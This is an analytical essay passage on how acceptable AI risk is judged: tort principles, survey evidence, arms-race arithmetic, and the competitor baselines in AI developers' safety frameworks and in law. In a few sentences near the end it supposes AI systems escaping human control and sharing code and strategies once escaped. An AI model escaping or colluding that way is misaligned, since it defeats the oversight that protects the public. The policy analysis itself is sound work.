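Fletcher (1972), in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, identified a different kind of permitted risk in tort law, which decides when someone who injures another person must pay. Fletcher argued that victims have a right to compensation for harm from *nonreciprocal* risks, which are greater in degree and different in order from those the victims impose in return. When people endanger one another about equally, each bears their own losses: "If we all drive, we must suffer the costs of ordinary driving."

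Two aeroplanes in the same airspace endanger each other equally, so a pilot is liable for a collision only after flying carelessly. Homeowners pose no danger to aeroplanes, so a pilot who crashes into a house is liable even without carelessness. Fletcher gives the same explanation for a famous English case in which a landowner's reservoir flooded a neighbour's coal mine and the landowner had to pay. In textile country, where many mills kept reservoirs, the risk would have been reciprocal and the neighbour would have had no such claim.

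Fletcher contrasts this with a test of *reasonableness*, under which victims bear the loss whenever an activity's benefits to the community exceed its costs. The maker of a sufficiently useful chatbot would then owe nothing to the few people it harms. Under Fletcher's own test, the maker must pay, however useful the chatbot is, if the risk was nonreciprocal and the maker has no excuse, such as having had no way to know of the danger.

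Fletcher's rule determines when someone must pay for the harm they cause, not whether they may impose the risk. His cases of liability without fault involve lawful activities that a court would not stop. A developer who imposes a nonreciprocal risk might therefore be free to deploy the system but still have to compensate everyone it injures.

Most risks from AI deployment are not reciprocal. A chatbot company exposes its users to bad advice, but they expose the company to nothing comparable. Automated cars come closer, because people in automated and human-driven cars endanger each other, but the company that runs the automated cars has no driver who could be hurt. Risks among users could become reciprocal if nearly everyone had an AI agent that made purchases and negotiated for them, and the agents sometimes harmed other people's interests. Fletcher reasons similarly that most households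 have pets, children or friends who create some risk for the neighbours, so the owner of a dog is not automatically liable, while the owner of a wild animal is. A problem with this reasoning is that a company could weaken its victims' claims just by selling more of its product.

AI developers would die in a human extinction like everyone else, but that doesn't mean they and the public impose equal dangers on one another. Two companies racing to build superintelligence endanger each other, like two aeroplanes flying close together. The rest of humanity is like the people on the ground, who face danger from the aeroplanes but pose no comparable danger to them.

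In *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, Slavny (2024) finds no compelling moral reason for Fletcher's principle and argues that two other considerations override it: how far each side could have avoided the risk, and who benefits from the activity. The two views agree about most AI products, since the developer can usually reduce the risk more easily than the user and also makes money from the product. They can differ over a diagnostic AI. Its patients impose no risk on the manufacturer, but they get better care, which on Slavny's view weakens their claim to compensation.

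### Normal risk and permitted risk in law

American courts also use a broader notion of normal risk. Walker (1992), in *The Concept of Baseline Risk in Tort Litigation*, explains that victims generally get no compensation for the ordinary dangers of daily life, such as the remote chance that another driver has a heart attack at the wheel. Even strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness, covers only the abnormal part of a danger. A company that trucks dynamite through a city is strictly liable if the dynamite explodes, but a pedestrian run over by the truck has to prove negligence, as after any other road accident.

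Applied to AI, the rule would separate a machine's ordinary dangers from its new ones. Tripping over a household robot is much like tripping over a vacuum cleaner. But if the robot misinterprets an instruction and mixes two cleaning products into a toxic gas, the harm to its owner is outside the normal risks of housework.

The level of risk considered normal can rise. Walker complains that courts call normal risk "everyday", "usual" or "common" without a settled definition. Under one legal test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. If chatbots invent medical facts for long enough, consumers will come to expect it, and a danger once seen as a defect will seem normal.

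German criminal law has a doctrine of permitted risk (*erlaubtes Risiko*). A driver who obeys every traffic rule and kills a child who runs into the road has caused the death but committed no crime, because the law allows the risk of careful driving. By analogy, an AI developer who followed all the safety rules would not be guilty of negligent killing if the remaining risk led to a death. This reasoning works only where the rules are detailed enough to distinguish careful from careless conduct. Traffic law specifies speeds and rights of way, while much of AI law still relies on general duties to manage risk. The doctrine also does not remove the duty to pay compensation, which in Germany the keeper of the car normally owes even if the driver did nothing wrong.

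### Accepting a risk and finding it acceptable

The first premise is that society permits activity A, but permission can mean several things. Behnam Taebi, a philosopher of technology, distinguishes *acceptance*, which means that people put up with a technology, from *ethical acceptability*, which depends on whether it is right to expose them to its risks. Accident records can at best show acceptance, so a claim of ethical acceptability needs a separate argument about who benefits, who had a choice and whether a safer alternative existed.

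People may put up with a danger because they don't know about it. Asbestos and leaded petrol were legal for decades, and in 1950 a manufacturer could have defended a new product as no worse than asbestos. People may also put up with a danger because it is familiar, as with the limit in research on children that is based on the risks of daily life.

People may also have no good alternative. Wimberly (2015), in another encyclopedia entry called *Acceptable Risk*, describes a dispute over whether individuals should decide for themselves how much risk to accept. Milton Friedman and Robert Nozick thought they should. Philip Pettit replied that discrimination pushes many people into accepting more risk than they would like, since an employer who knows a worker has few other options can skip safety measures. Similarly, when someone confides in a chatbot because a therapist costs too much, their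 use of it doesn't show that they find its risk acceptable.

Troxell, Pinkowitz and Paglioni (2026) argue in *Beyond the Triplet* that calling a hazard a "risk" implies that people are willing to accept it, when they may not be. They add that once people call it a risk, the hazard can stay in place during the long analyses that follow.

Public opposition does not settle whether a technology is acceptable, since some people reject vaccines whose benefits far exceed their dangers. Consistency does not settle it either, because a government that regulates robots more strictly than motorcycles can fix the inconsistency by tightening the rules for motorcycles.

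### The conditions that come with a permission

Countries let people impose the risks of driving on others only under certain conditions. Drivers must be licensed, their vehicles must be registered and insured, and they must obey speed limits on roads that the police patrol. A motorist who refuses to buy compulsory insurance breaks the law even with a perfect driving record. An AI developer who uses driving's level of risk as a baseline without accepting any such conditions is asking for more leeway than motorists get.

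The developer could accept equivalent conditions, such as registration, compulsory insurance, accident reports and a regulator with the power to withdraw the product. In *Acceptable Misalignment*, van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) make a related proposal for robots that keep learning in use. They think some harmful behaviour is unavoidable, and that the remaining risk is acceptable only if it is limited, justified and open to reassessment. They compare this with building a playground, where some children will always fall, so the builders keep the heights low and the ground soft. On this view, a robot would not be acceptable just because it injured only as many children as a playground does. Its maker would still have to limit the harm and justify it.

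Permitting one activity also doesn't commit a society to permitting another that carries the same risk. For example, a country that tolerates 1,200 road deaths a year has not agreed to tolerate 1,200 more deaths from chatbots.

### A library, a car or a drink

The result also depends on who picks activity A, because a company will want to compare its product with a more dangerous activity than its critics will. Suppose that a chatbot contributes to the deaths of 2 in every 100,000 users each year. It looks fairly safe compared with driving, which kills about 10 in 100,000 by TU Delft's figure. Its risk looks trivial compared with drinking in a country where alcohol kills 50 in 100,000, but alarming compared with using a public library, which kills almost nobody.

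Chatbots are only partly comparable to libraries, cars or alcohol. Like a library, a chatbot provides information, but it can also reply to the user, agree with a delusion and keep a conversation going late at night. Cars kill bystanders, whereas bad advice from a chatbot mostly endangers its user. Drinkers generally know that alcohol is dangerous, and shops are not allowed to sell it to children. A counsellor may be a closer match for a chatbot that people use for emotional support, and many places require counsellors to have a licence.

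A regulator could make manipulation harder by listing the comparable activities before seeing the company's risk estimate, then applying the strictest limit among them. But the regulator would have to justify the list, for example by showing that the activities have similar benefits or similarly vulnerable users, and the argument would then depend mostly on that justification.

### Asking people directly

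In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues tested Starr's approach by asking 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. The participants then said how much safer each would have to be to be acceptable, or how much riskier it could be and still be acceptable.

The participants generally thought existing risks were too high, whereas they should have found most of them acceptable if those risks reflected a balance that society had settled on. They also saw little relation between an activity's existing risk and its benefits. The level of risk they considered acceptable did rise with benefit, however, so Starr was partly right that people will accept more danger in return for more benefit. Qualities of the risks other than size also helped predict how much danger they would accept for a given benefit.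 The group was small and unrepresentative, which weakens the study's exact numbers more than its challenge to Starr's method.

People also seem to demand more safety from a machine than from a person who does the same job. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, surveyed 499 people. Some judged whether they would accept various frequencies of traffic deaths from automated cars, and others did so for human-driven cars. Automated cars had to be four to five times as safe to be equally accepted. In the invented country, where human drivers cause 10 deaths per billion kilometres, an automated car would have to cause no more than 2 to 2.5. The car that causes 6 would fail, although it would save 480 lives a year. The survey measured only what people accept, and a regulator who used it to set the standard would need a good reason for letting those 480 people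 die.

In *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (2026), University of Queensland researcher Noetel reports that 94% of 933 Australians expected AI systems to meet or exceed the safety standards of commercial aviation. The university's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) puts aviation's risk of death at 1 in 30 million per flight, or about 150 deaths a year, and reports that experts assess AI's risk as at least 4,000 times higher.

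That expectation is hard to turn into a limit. Multiplying 150 deaths by 4,000 gives 600,000 a year, which fits Noetel's image of five Dreamliners crashing every day, so the comparison seems to be between total deaths. A limit of 1 in 30 million per conversation would allow a chatbot with a billion conversations a week to contribute to about 1,700 deaths a year, more than ten times aviation's total. Most respondents probably just meant that AI should be very safe.

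Asking people for the maximum probability of catastrophe they would accept would have a different weakness, because people struggle to compare very small probabilities. Zeckhauser and Viscusi (1990), in *Risk within Reason*, warn that people have great difficulty telling a risk of 1 in 10 million from one of 1 in 100,000. Many proposed limits on extinction risk are smaller than either.

American polls in September 2026 asked about worries and priorities instead. Public First polled Americans online for Politico from 13 to 15 September. Sputnik's *民調：大多數美國人認為人工智能毀滅人類的風險真實存在* (2026), a report from the Russian state news agency, gives these results:

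| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| How great is the risk that AI will destroy humanity? | Almost certain to happen 17%, large or moderate 46%, small 15%, none 7% |
| Would it be acceptable for the US to fall behind other countries in AI if that were needed for safer systems? | Acceptable 43%, would rather take risks to lead 37% |
| Should developers pause work on more advanced AI? | Pause 48%, continue 31% |

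Other polls that month had similar results. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies.

These answers don't show what probability of catastrophe people would tolerate. They also came at an unusual moment, since Axios had reported an online panic over researchers' estimates only days before the Politico poll. But more people wanted to pause than to continue, which counts against the claim that the public has already accepted the risks of advanced AI.

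### Arms races and publicly set limits

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) argues that AI companies have pushed aside publicly set risk limits. In their account, elected representatives, regulators and experts decided through public deliberation which nuclear power risks were acceptable, even during the Cold War. Starr had worked on the atomic bomb, yet he thought that in a democracy the technologist's job ended with estimating the risks. Khlaaf and Myers West say that AI companies and some AI safety organisations now use a supposed arms race with China to justify setting their own, looser limits.

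They contrast the companies' safety frameworks with ordinary safety engineering. Under the strictest standard they describe, a safety function may fail no more than 1 in 10,000 of the times it is needed. A company's promise that its model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe" includes no such figure, so outsiders can't check whether the company has kept to an agreed limit. They also reject average human performance as a limit for military AI, because AI failures differ unpredictably from human mistakes.

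The paper's account of history is somewhat rosy. The United States tested nuclear weapons in the open air in Nevada until 1962, spreading fallout over people who had no say in it, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did not adopt its safety goals until 1986, nearly thirty years after the country's first commercial nuclear plant opened. The paper's doubts about what AI can do also look less justified now. Neither point weakens its main claim that the people who profit from a risk should not decide how much of it everyone else must bear.

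Defenders of faster development reply that falling behind is also a risk. In a 2025 speech, US Vice President J. D. Vance said that the AI future was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". The serious version of this reply changes R0, because if one country holds back, a less careful rival may build the same technology first.

Whether that justifies looser limits depends on the numbers. Suppose that a careful developer's system has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, but the delay gives a rival a 40% chance of finishing first. Cutting safeguards raises the developer's own risk to 3% and reduces the rival's chance of winning to 10%. If only the winner's system matters and the rival's has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, then:

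careful: 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 5% = 2.6%

rushed: 0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 5% = 3.2%

Here rushing makes everyone less safe. It would reduce the total risk only if the rival's system had more than a 7% chance of causing a catastrophe. That threshold assumes the rival doesn't respond by cutting its own safeguards. If it does, the developer could lose the lead and still be left with the extra risk from rushing. The case for rushing therefore depends heavily on how dangerous the rival's system would be, which the developer can hardly know and has a strong incentive to exaggerate.

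## The risk that other AI models already pose

The case for rushing an AI system depends on how dangerous rival systems are, and AI companies make a similar comparison for ordinary releases. They set the baseline, R0, at the risk that exists with other companies' models already in use, and ask how much a new model would add. The argument is that if a terrorist can already get the same help from a rival's model, withholding the new one protects nobody and deprives honest users of its benefits.

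### From open models to company policies

The term *marginal risk* became common in AI during a 2024 debate about open models, whose weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) anyone can download. A developer can't recall an open model or stop people from removing its safeguards, so some policymakers wanted to restrict such releases. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues (2024) replied in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that critics had to show how much an open model adds to the dangers people already face from search engines, closed models and other technology.

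The method proposed by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues starts with a specific threat, such as scam emails. Researchers work out how common the threat is without open models and how well existing defences, such as spam filters, cope with it. They then estimate how much risk an open model would add and how easily people could defend against it. When Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues applied this method to earlier studies of misuse, they found too little evidence to establish whether the marginal risk was high or low.

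Companies then began to apply the idea to their own closed models, including rival models in the baseline. By October 2025, 13 organisations had published safety frameworks, which set out how a developer will assess and limit severe risks. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of these organisations (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred, openly or by implication, to risk relative to competitors' models.

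Few other industries judge a new product against the risk that competitors' products already pose. Williams and colleagues remark that it is hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. They find a closer parallel in biology, where one more laboratory working on a virus may add little risk if several already handle it, but those laboratories are strictly regulated. The railway rule GAMAB also compares a new system with existing ones, but a new railway usually replaces an old service, while a new AI model usually becomes available alongside the existing ones.

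### Four comparison cases

A model's marginal risk can be high or low depending on what the model is compared with. Suppose researchers give people with basic scientific training a difficult laboratory task that resembles one step in making a weapon. With help from a new AI model, 30% succeed. The table gives invented success rates for four alternatives.

| What people could use instead | Success rate | Added by the new model |
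|---|---|---|
| Internet search, no AI | 10% | 20 points |
| The best AI models of 2023 | 13% | 17 points |
| The developer's previous model | 27% | 3 points |
| A competitor's most helpful model | 32% | −2 points |

Comparing a model with no AI measures how far AI as a whole has changed the danger. Comparing it with the AI available in a fixed year gives similar information and may be easier, since researchers can still run an old model but will struggle to find volunteers who have never learned anything from a chatbot. Comparison with the developer's previous model helps to decide how much of an earlier safety assessment still applies, although small changes can add up over successive models, as they can in a chain of medical devices that each match the one before. Comparison with a competitor's model shows whether attackers would gain anything they can't already get.

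The last result can change even if the new model stays the same. If the competitor strengthens its safeguards and its model's figure falls to 20%, the new model goes from subtracting 2 points to adding 10. An open model is a more stable baseline than a closed one because nobody can recall it after people have downloaded it, whereas a company can fix or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers.

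### Pre-AI and post-AI baselines

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Chen and Alaga, 2025) distinguishes two types of baseline. A *pre-AI baseline* leaves out modern AI systems, for example by assuming 2023-level technology. A *post-AI baseline* includes the most dangerous models already available. The label "pre-AI" is slightly loose, because ChatGPT came out in 2022, but 2023 models were far weaker than today's.

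Chen and Alaga reviewed developers' safety policies and found that the policies did not consistently specify which type of baseline they used. When a company reports that its model adds little risk, readers may not know whether it compared the model with a search engine or with a rival model that already gives dangerous help.

They worry most that, with post-AI baselines, every model can look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable. If a rule lets each release add up to 5% to the existing risk, ten releases can raise it by 63%, as in the chain of medical devices, and 15 can more than double it. If the rule instead capped total risk at 5% above the original level, a first release that added 5% would use up the whole allowance.

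The post *marginal risk is bs*, on the forum LessWrong, points out that a stricter limit per release doesn't solve the problem, because developers can take smaller steps. If each release may add only 1% to the total risk, 49 releases can still raise it by 63%. If ten companies each add 1% a month, the total rises by about 10% a month and more than triples in a year. The post suggests limiting how fast a developer may add risk, though its author had not seen anyone propose such a rule. This would slow the growth, but the total could still rise indefinitely.

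These sums describe what the rule permits and aren't a forecast. Many releases add no risk, and better defences, such as faster vaccine production, can reduce the total risk. But a company that checks only the risk it adds will not notice if the total is rising. Williams and colleagues report that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the large AI developers set up, has warned of "risk creep".

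### Anthropic's policy

Anthropic has changed how it accounts for the risk from competitors' models several times. Its original 2023 policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. From October 2024, the company could consider lowering its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protections. Anthropic said that its own addition to the risk would then be small.

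Anthropic then completely rewrote its policy in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. It uses different baselines for different purposes.

One threshold covers new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model to do work that would "otherwise" require one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. A footnote illustrates "otherwise" with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. This baseline stays fixed as competitors release stronger models, so Anthropic's model crosses the threshold if it can replace the specialist, even if a rival's 2026 model already can.

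Another threshold, for AI that automates AI research, uses past progress as its baseline. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. A doubling in the speed of AI progress also crosses it if automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic measures the doubling against both the rate it would expect and the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed significantly to the research.

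In July, Anthropic clarified that steady progress doesn't count toward this part of the threshold, even if progress would be far slower without AI tools. Suppose research has become so hard that progress would have fallen to half its old rate, but AI tools have restored it. Progress is then twice as fast as it would be without those tools, but no faster than it was in the past. Anthropic compares progress with the past because the threshold should detect the start of a runaway acceleration, and a steady trend may continue as it is. The drawback is that researchers could become heavily dependent on AI without crossing this part of the threshold.

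When Anthropic decides whether to go ahead with a model, it may also take competitors' risk into account. It calls this *marginal risk analysis*, and defines it as arguing that its own systems' risks are relatively lower given "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Special disclosure rules apply if Anthropic finds that the absolute risk from systems like its own is high across the industry and justifies going ahead partly on marginal grounds. Its Risk Report, a document it publishes every three to six months, must then cover:

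- how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors
- how the comparison affected its assessment of the risk
- what benefits come from keeping its models in use or developing stronger ones
- what it has done to warn the public and to encourage regulation.

If the marginal argument plays a "major role" in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose the board, must explicitly approve the report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, make the final decision.

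These are real checks, but the company decides when they apply. When the argument plays only a minor part, the company must make the disclosures but doesn't need the board vote, and interpreting the policy is one of the Responsible Scaling Officer's duties. The argument also depends heavily on the word "unavoidably". Each company could avoid the risk from its own systems, so that risk is unavoidable only for its rivals. If every developer reasons this way, each can cite the others to excuse the risk it adds.

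Anthropic promises to acknowledge when its models pose a significant absolute risk, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models. However, its February 2026 *Risk Report* uses "absolute" in an unusual sense, to mean the risk that would exist if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. Suppose there are ten developers, Anthropic's systems carry a 0.1% yearly chance of catastrophe, and each of the other nine developers' systems carries a 0.5% chance. The "absolute" risk would be about 1% a year, while the real industry-wide risk would be about 4.5%. The 1% figure is useful for judging Anthropic's conduct, because Anthropic can't use other developers' worse behavior as an excuse, but the public can learn little from it about the danger they actually face.

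In that report, Anthropic assessed four catastrophic risks and rated each low or very low, though with substantial uncertainty about new kinds of weapons. It concluded that its work passed a cost-benefit test. Because the ratings were this low, it did not need to rely on the risk that competitors' models already pose.

The policy also includes promises that depend on what competitors do. They apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all relevant competitors can make that argument, it will match or exceed their protections, and delay its model if necessary.

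Neither promise covers a careless competitor that is close behind, which is when a company will be most tempted to use a competitor baseline. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

METR, an independent evaluator with access to non-public data, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Two weeks later, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reported that Anthropic had activated part of its safety framework.

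### Other developers' conditions

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets more explicit conditions for weakening safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It may then adjust its own safeguards only if it judges that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to show that they are stronger.

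Keeping its safeguards stronger than the competitor's prevents OpenAI from becoming the least careful company, but it doesn't set a minimum standard. If the least careful developer weakens its safeguards again, OpenAI can weaken its own and still remain slightly better.

Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 describes some protections as effective for society "only if all relevant organisations provide similar levels of protection". It allows the company to adjust its recommended security if, for example, a model is not meaningfully more capable than publicly available models with weaker security. The February 2025 version went further, saying that the company's adoption of its protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

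Meta's February 2025 framework applies a strict but-for test. A model reaches the "critical" level only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without "this particular model". This test fails whenever either of two models would be enough for an attack. If two companies release equally dangerous models of this kind in the same week, each can truthfully claim that the attack would have been possible without its own model, so neither model is critical.

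Microsoft's and Amazon's frameworks from the same month are less specific. Microsoft compares a model with available tools, including open models. Amazon compares it with public research and existing tools "such as internet search", which may or may not include other AI models.

### European and Californian rules

Developers can voluntarily sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign must set criteria in advance for acceptable systemic risk, and go ahead with a model only if it meets them. Showing that a model adds acceptably little risk compared with a competitor's is therefore not enough by itself.

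The code still allows lighter testing for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, which must meet safety conditions of its own. The developer has to know a good deal about the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards. Developers rarely know this much about a rival's model, so in practice they usually compare a new model with their own earlier ones.

For security against theft, the code allows a comparison with other companies' models. It exempts a model that is less capable than one anyone can already download. A thief would gain little by stealing such a model. Williams and colleagues are less sure whether the code allows the same comparison for safety measures, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests.

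California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025), requires large developers to publish and follow safety frameworks, but it sets no maximum probability for a catastrophic risk. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must be of a listed kind, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

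SB 53 does not count the risk from information that is already publicly available in substantially similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore point to a textbook or website with the same information, but not to a rival's chatbot. California has in effect chosen a pre-AI baseline for information. The distinction may become harder to apply as websites fill up with AI-written text, because a dangerous answer from a chatbot could become a public source once somebody posts it.

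### The danger of pausing alone

The best argument for a competitor baseline is that developers face a collective action problem. Anthropic gave this reason in its 2026 policy for dropping its earlier promise to keep its own models' risk acceptable whatever other developers did. It argued that if one careful developer stopped to improve its safeguards while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic thought this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for.

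The reasoning is sound under some assumptions. Suppose two developers are equally likely to build a powerful system first, and only the first system matters. The careful developer's system has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the careless developer's has a 10% chance.

| What the developers do | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Both continue | 6% |
| The careful one pauses, the careless one continues | 10% |
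| Both wait until they can cut the risk to 1% | 1% |
| Both continue, and the careful one drops to the careless one's standard | 10% |

A lone pause raises the risk by 4 points, while a joint pause lowers it by 5. But if the careful developer lowers its safeguards to its rival's standard, the risk is as high as if it had paused alone. On these numbers, the argument supports continuing to compete with strong safeguards and gives no reason to weaken them.

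Weaker safeguards could still lower the total risk if they kept the careful developer ahead of a much more dangerous rival. But the developer can hardly know how dangerous its rival's system would be, and it benefits from overestimating the danger, as in the supposed arms race with China.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) uses a different baseline, a world without Anthropic. He argues that the company can make the whole industry safer by publishing safety techniques and attracting staff who care about them. When recruits accept a job, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in it. He calls this a "Race to the Top". A commenter on *marginal risk is bs* similarly says that people at Anthropic justify their work by how it improves the odds of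 a good future rather than by how little risk they add.

Anthropic's rivals might be less advanced if Anthropic didn't exist, but nobody can observe that world. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews AI companies' safety documents, lists several ways the company speeds up others: rivals train their own models on Claude's answers and use Claude in their research, and Anthropic's success attracts investment to the field. Amodei accepts that leading the field also accelerates it.

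A company can help create the competitor baseline it is judged against, which is a serious problem for such baselines in general. The rule R1 − R0 ≤ T treats the baseline risk, R0, as something that would have existed anyway. But if a company's earlier releases helped its competitors catch up, the company caused some of that risk. It could release a model, wait for others to copy it, and then cite the copies to show that its next model adds little risk.

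Amodei still thinks that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. But he now wants the leading companies to slow down and proposes laws that would limit their speed. Mowshowitz notes that the United States did not lose to China when OpenAI paused its training runs for two weeks in 2026 after a series of safety failures. This is a little evidence that the country can tolerate a short pause, but two weeks is too short to show what would happen in a pause of a year.

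In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) judged that being honest about these constraints is better than making promises a company won't keep. It also worried that other companies would use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

### When a rival's model leaves the total unchanged

Before a company weakens a safeguard, it has to establish that a rival's model is as capable as its own, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that weakening its own would not meaningfully raise the total risk. Williams and colleagues find that all three are hard to establish. In May 2025 Anthropic could not tell whether its own model, Claude Opus 4, had passed the threshold for stronger protections, so it applied them as a precaution. It would know far less about a rival's model. Outsiders may not see all of a rival's safeguards, and the rival may exaggerate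 its model's abilities in public.

Even with perfect information, the total stays the same only under certain conditions. For deliberate misuse, Williams and colleagues name three.

A rival's model with weaker safeguards adds to the baseline risk only if attackers know about it. If 100 would-be attackers use a famous chatbot and only 10 of them have heard of an obscure one that gives dangerous help, then weakening the famous chatbot's safeguards so that it gives the same help puts that help within reach of 90 more people.

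Attackers must also be able to switch easily between models. Switching is often easy between two chatbots on the web, but harder when the alternative is an open model that needs expensive computers and technical skill to run. A web service can therefore still add risk when an equally dangerous open model is available.

The third condition is that attackers gain nothing by using two models together. Williams and colleagues think this condition is unlikely to hold, and cite work by Erik Jones and colleagues (2024) on combining models. One model may be better at planning and another at writing code, so an attacker with access to both can do more than with either one alone. If so, a company that removes its safeguards adds risk even when an equally capable model is already unprotected.

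The number of accidents depends on how many people use a system and how much they use it. Suppose a rival's chatbot has weak safeguards and seriously harms 1 in a million of its 100 million users each year, or 100 people. A more careful company has 500 million users and harms 1 in 10 million of them, or 50 people. If the careful company lowers its safeguards to the rival's level, it will harm 500 people a year, and the total will rise from 150 to 600, even though its system will be no more dangerous per user than the rival's.

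The argument is even weaker when the danger is that an AI system escapes human control. If two systems each have an independent 1% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is 1.99%. Williams and colleagues add that escaped systems might exchange code and strategies, which could make their combined danger greater than the sum of their separate dangers.

A competitor baseline is therefore easiest to defend when an attacker wants information or help that a well-known, easily available model already provides, and a second model would add nothing. The defense is strongest when the existing model is downloadable, because nobody can withdraw it. The baseline doesn't apply at all to a user in crisis who confides in a chatbot.

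Weakening safeguards can also expose a company to legal liability. Once it has protected people against a danger, it can hardly claim that the danger was unforeseeable. Some courts also hold each contributor to a harm liable even when the others would have caused it anyway.

### Who adds the risk?

*marginal risk is bs* originally estimated that one developer's marginal risk should be only three to ten times lower than the total, because there are between three and ten leading developers. A commenter gave a counterexample in which three developers each have an independent 80% chance of building a superintelligent system. Any such system has a 90% chance of being catastrophic, and the first one built determines the outcome.

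| Developers | Chance that at least one succeeds | Chance of catastrophe | Added by the latest developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

The three developers are identical and equally likely to cause the catastrophe. But the one a regulator counts first adds 25 times as much risk as the one counted third, so each developer's share of the blame depends entirely on the order of counting.

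Each company will count itself last, since the other two already exist, and will report that it adds 2.88 points of risk. The three reported figures add up to 8.64 points out of a total risk of 89.28, so about 90% of the risk is not attributed to any company.

One fix is to average each developer's added risk over every possible order, which gives each of them 29.76 points, or a third of the total. This shares responsibility more fairly, but it doesn't show how much the risk would fall if developers quit. It falls by only 2.88 points if one quits, and by 89.28 if all three quit together. The 2.88 figure is the right one for a company that can control only its own actions, and 89.28 is right for a government or a treaty that can bind all three. The commenter agreed that the calculation leaves out coordination and that having more developers makes an agreement harder to keep.

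The result assumes that only the first system matters. If each developer's system has its own independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the three add 1, 0.99 and 0.98 percentage points of risk, and the order hardly matters. If the systems share technology and the 1% is the chance that all three contain the same fatal flaw, the first adds the whole risk and the others add nothing. The post's author later accepted both points in a footnote, and noted that competition between more developers might also lead them all to take greater risks.

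To make its moral objection, the post describes a careless laboratory that has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic and learns that another laboratory is just as careless. This does not make the first laboratory's conduct acceptable. But a correct calculation of marginal risk leads to the same conclusion, because the first laboratory still adds 0.99 percentage points to the monthly chance of a pandemic. The other laboratory's carelessness would matter to the calculation only if a second pandemic did no further harm after the first. A company uses marginal analysis as an excuse when it assumes without evidence that its risk overlaps with its rivals' risks.

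Where they do overlap, the moral objection is harder to answer by calculating added risk. If ten people push a car off a cliff when any nine of them could have done it, no one person's push makes a difference. Most people would still blame all ten, because each took part in something they could have stopped together.

### Proposed repairs

A fixed baseline, such as the best AI models of 2023, stops the drift, as it does with medical devices. The comparison should add only the new model to the world of 2023, without anything else released since. Otherwise a harmless translation program would fail because other companies had already raised the total risk.

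A fixed baseline date becomes more artificial over time, as people learn from AI and defences change. It also can't show whether withholding one model would make anyone safer today. Suppose a downloadable model already gives novices all the help with the laboratory task that a new model would give. The new model would still look dangerous compared with 2023, but keeping it off the market would achieve almost nothing. A company therefore needs a post-AI comparison to predict the effect of its own decision, and a pre-AI comparison to show how far AI has raised the danger overall.

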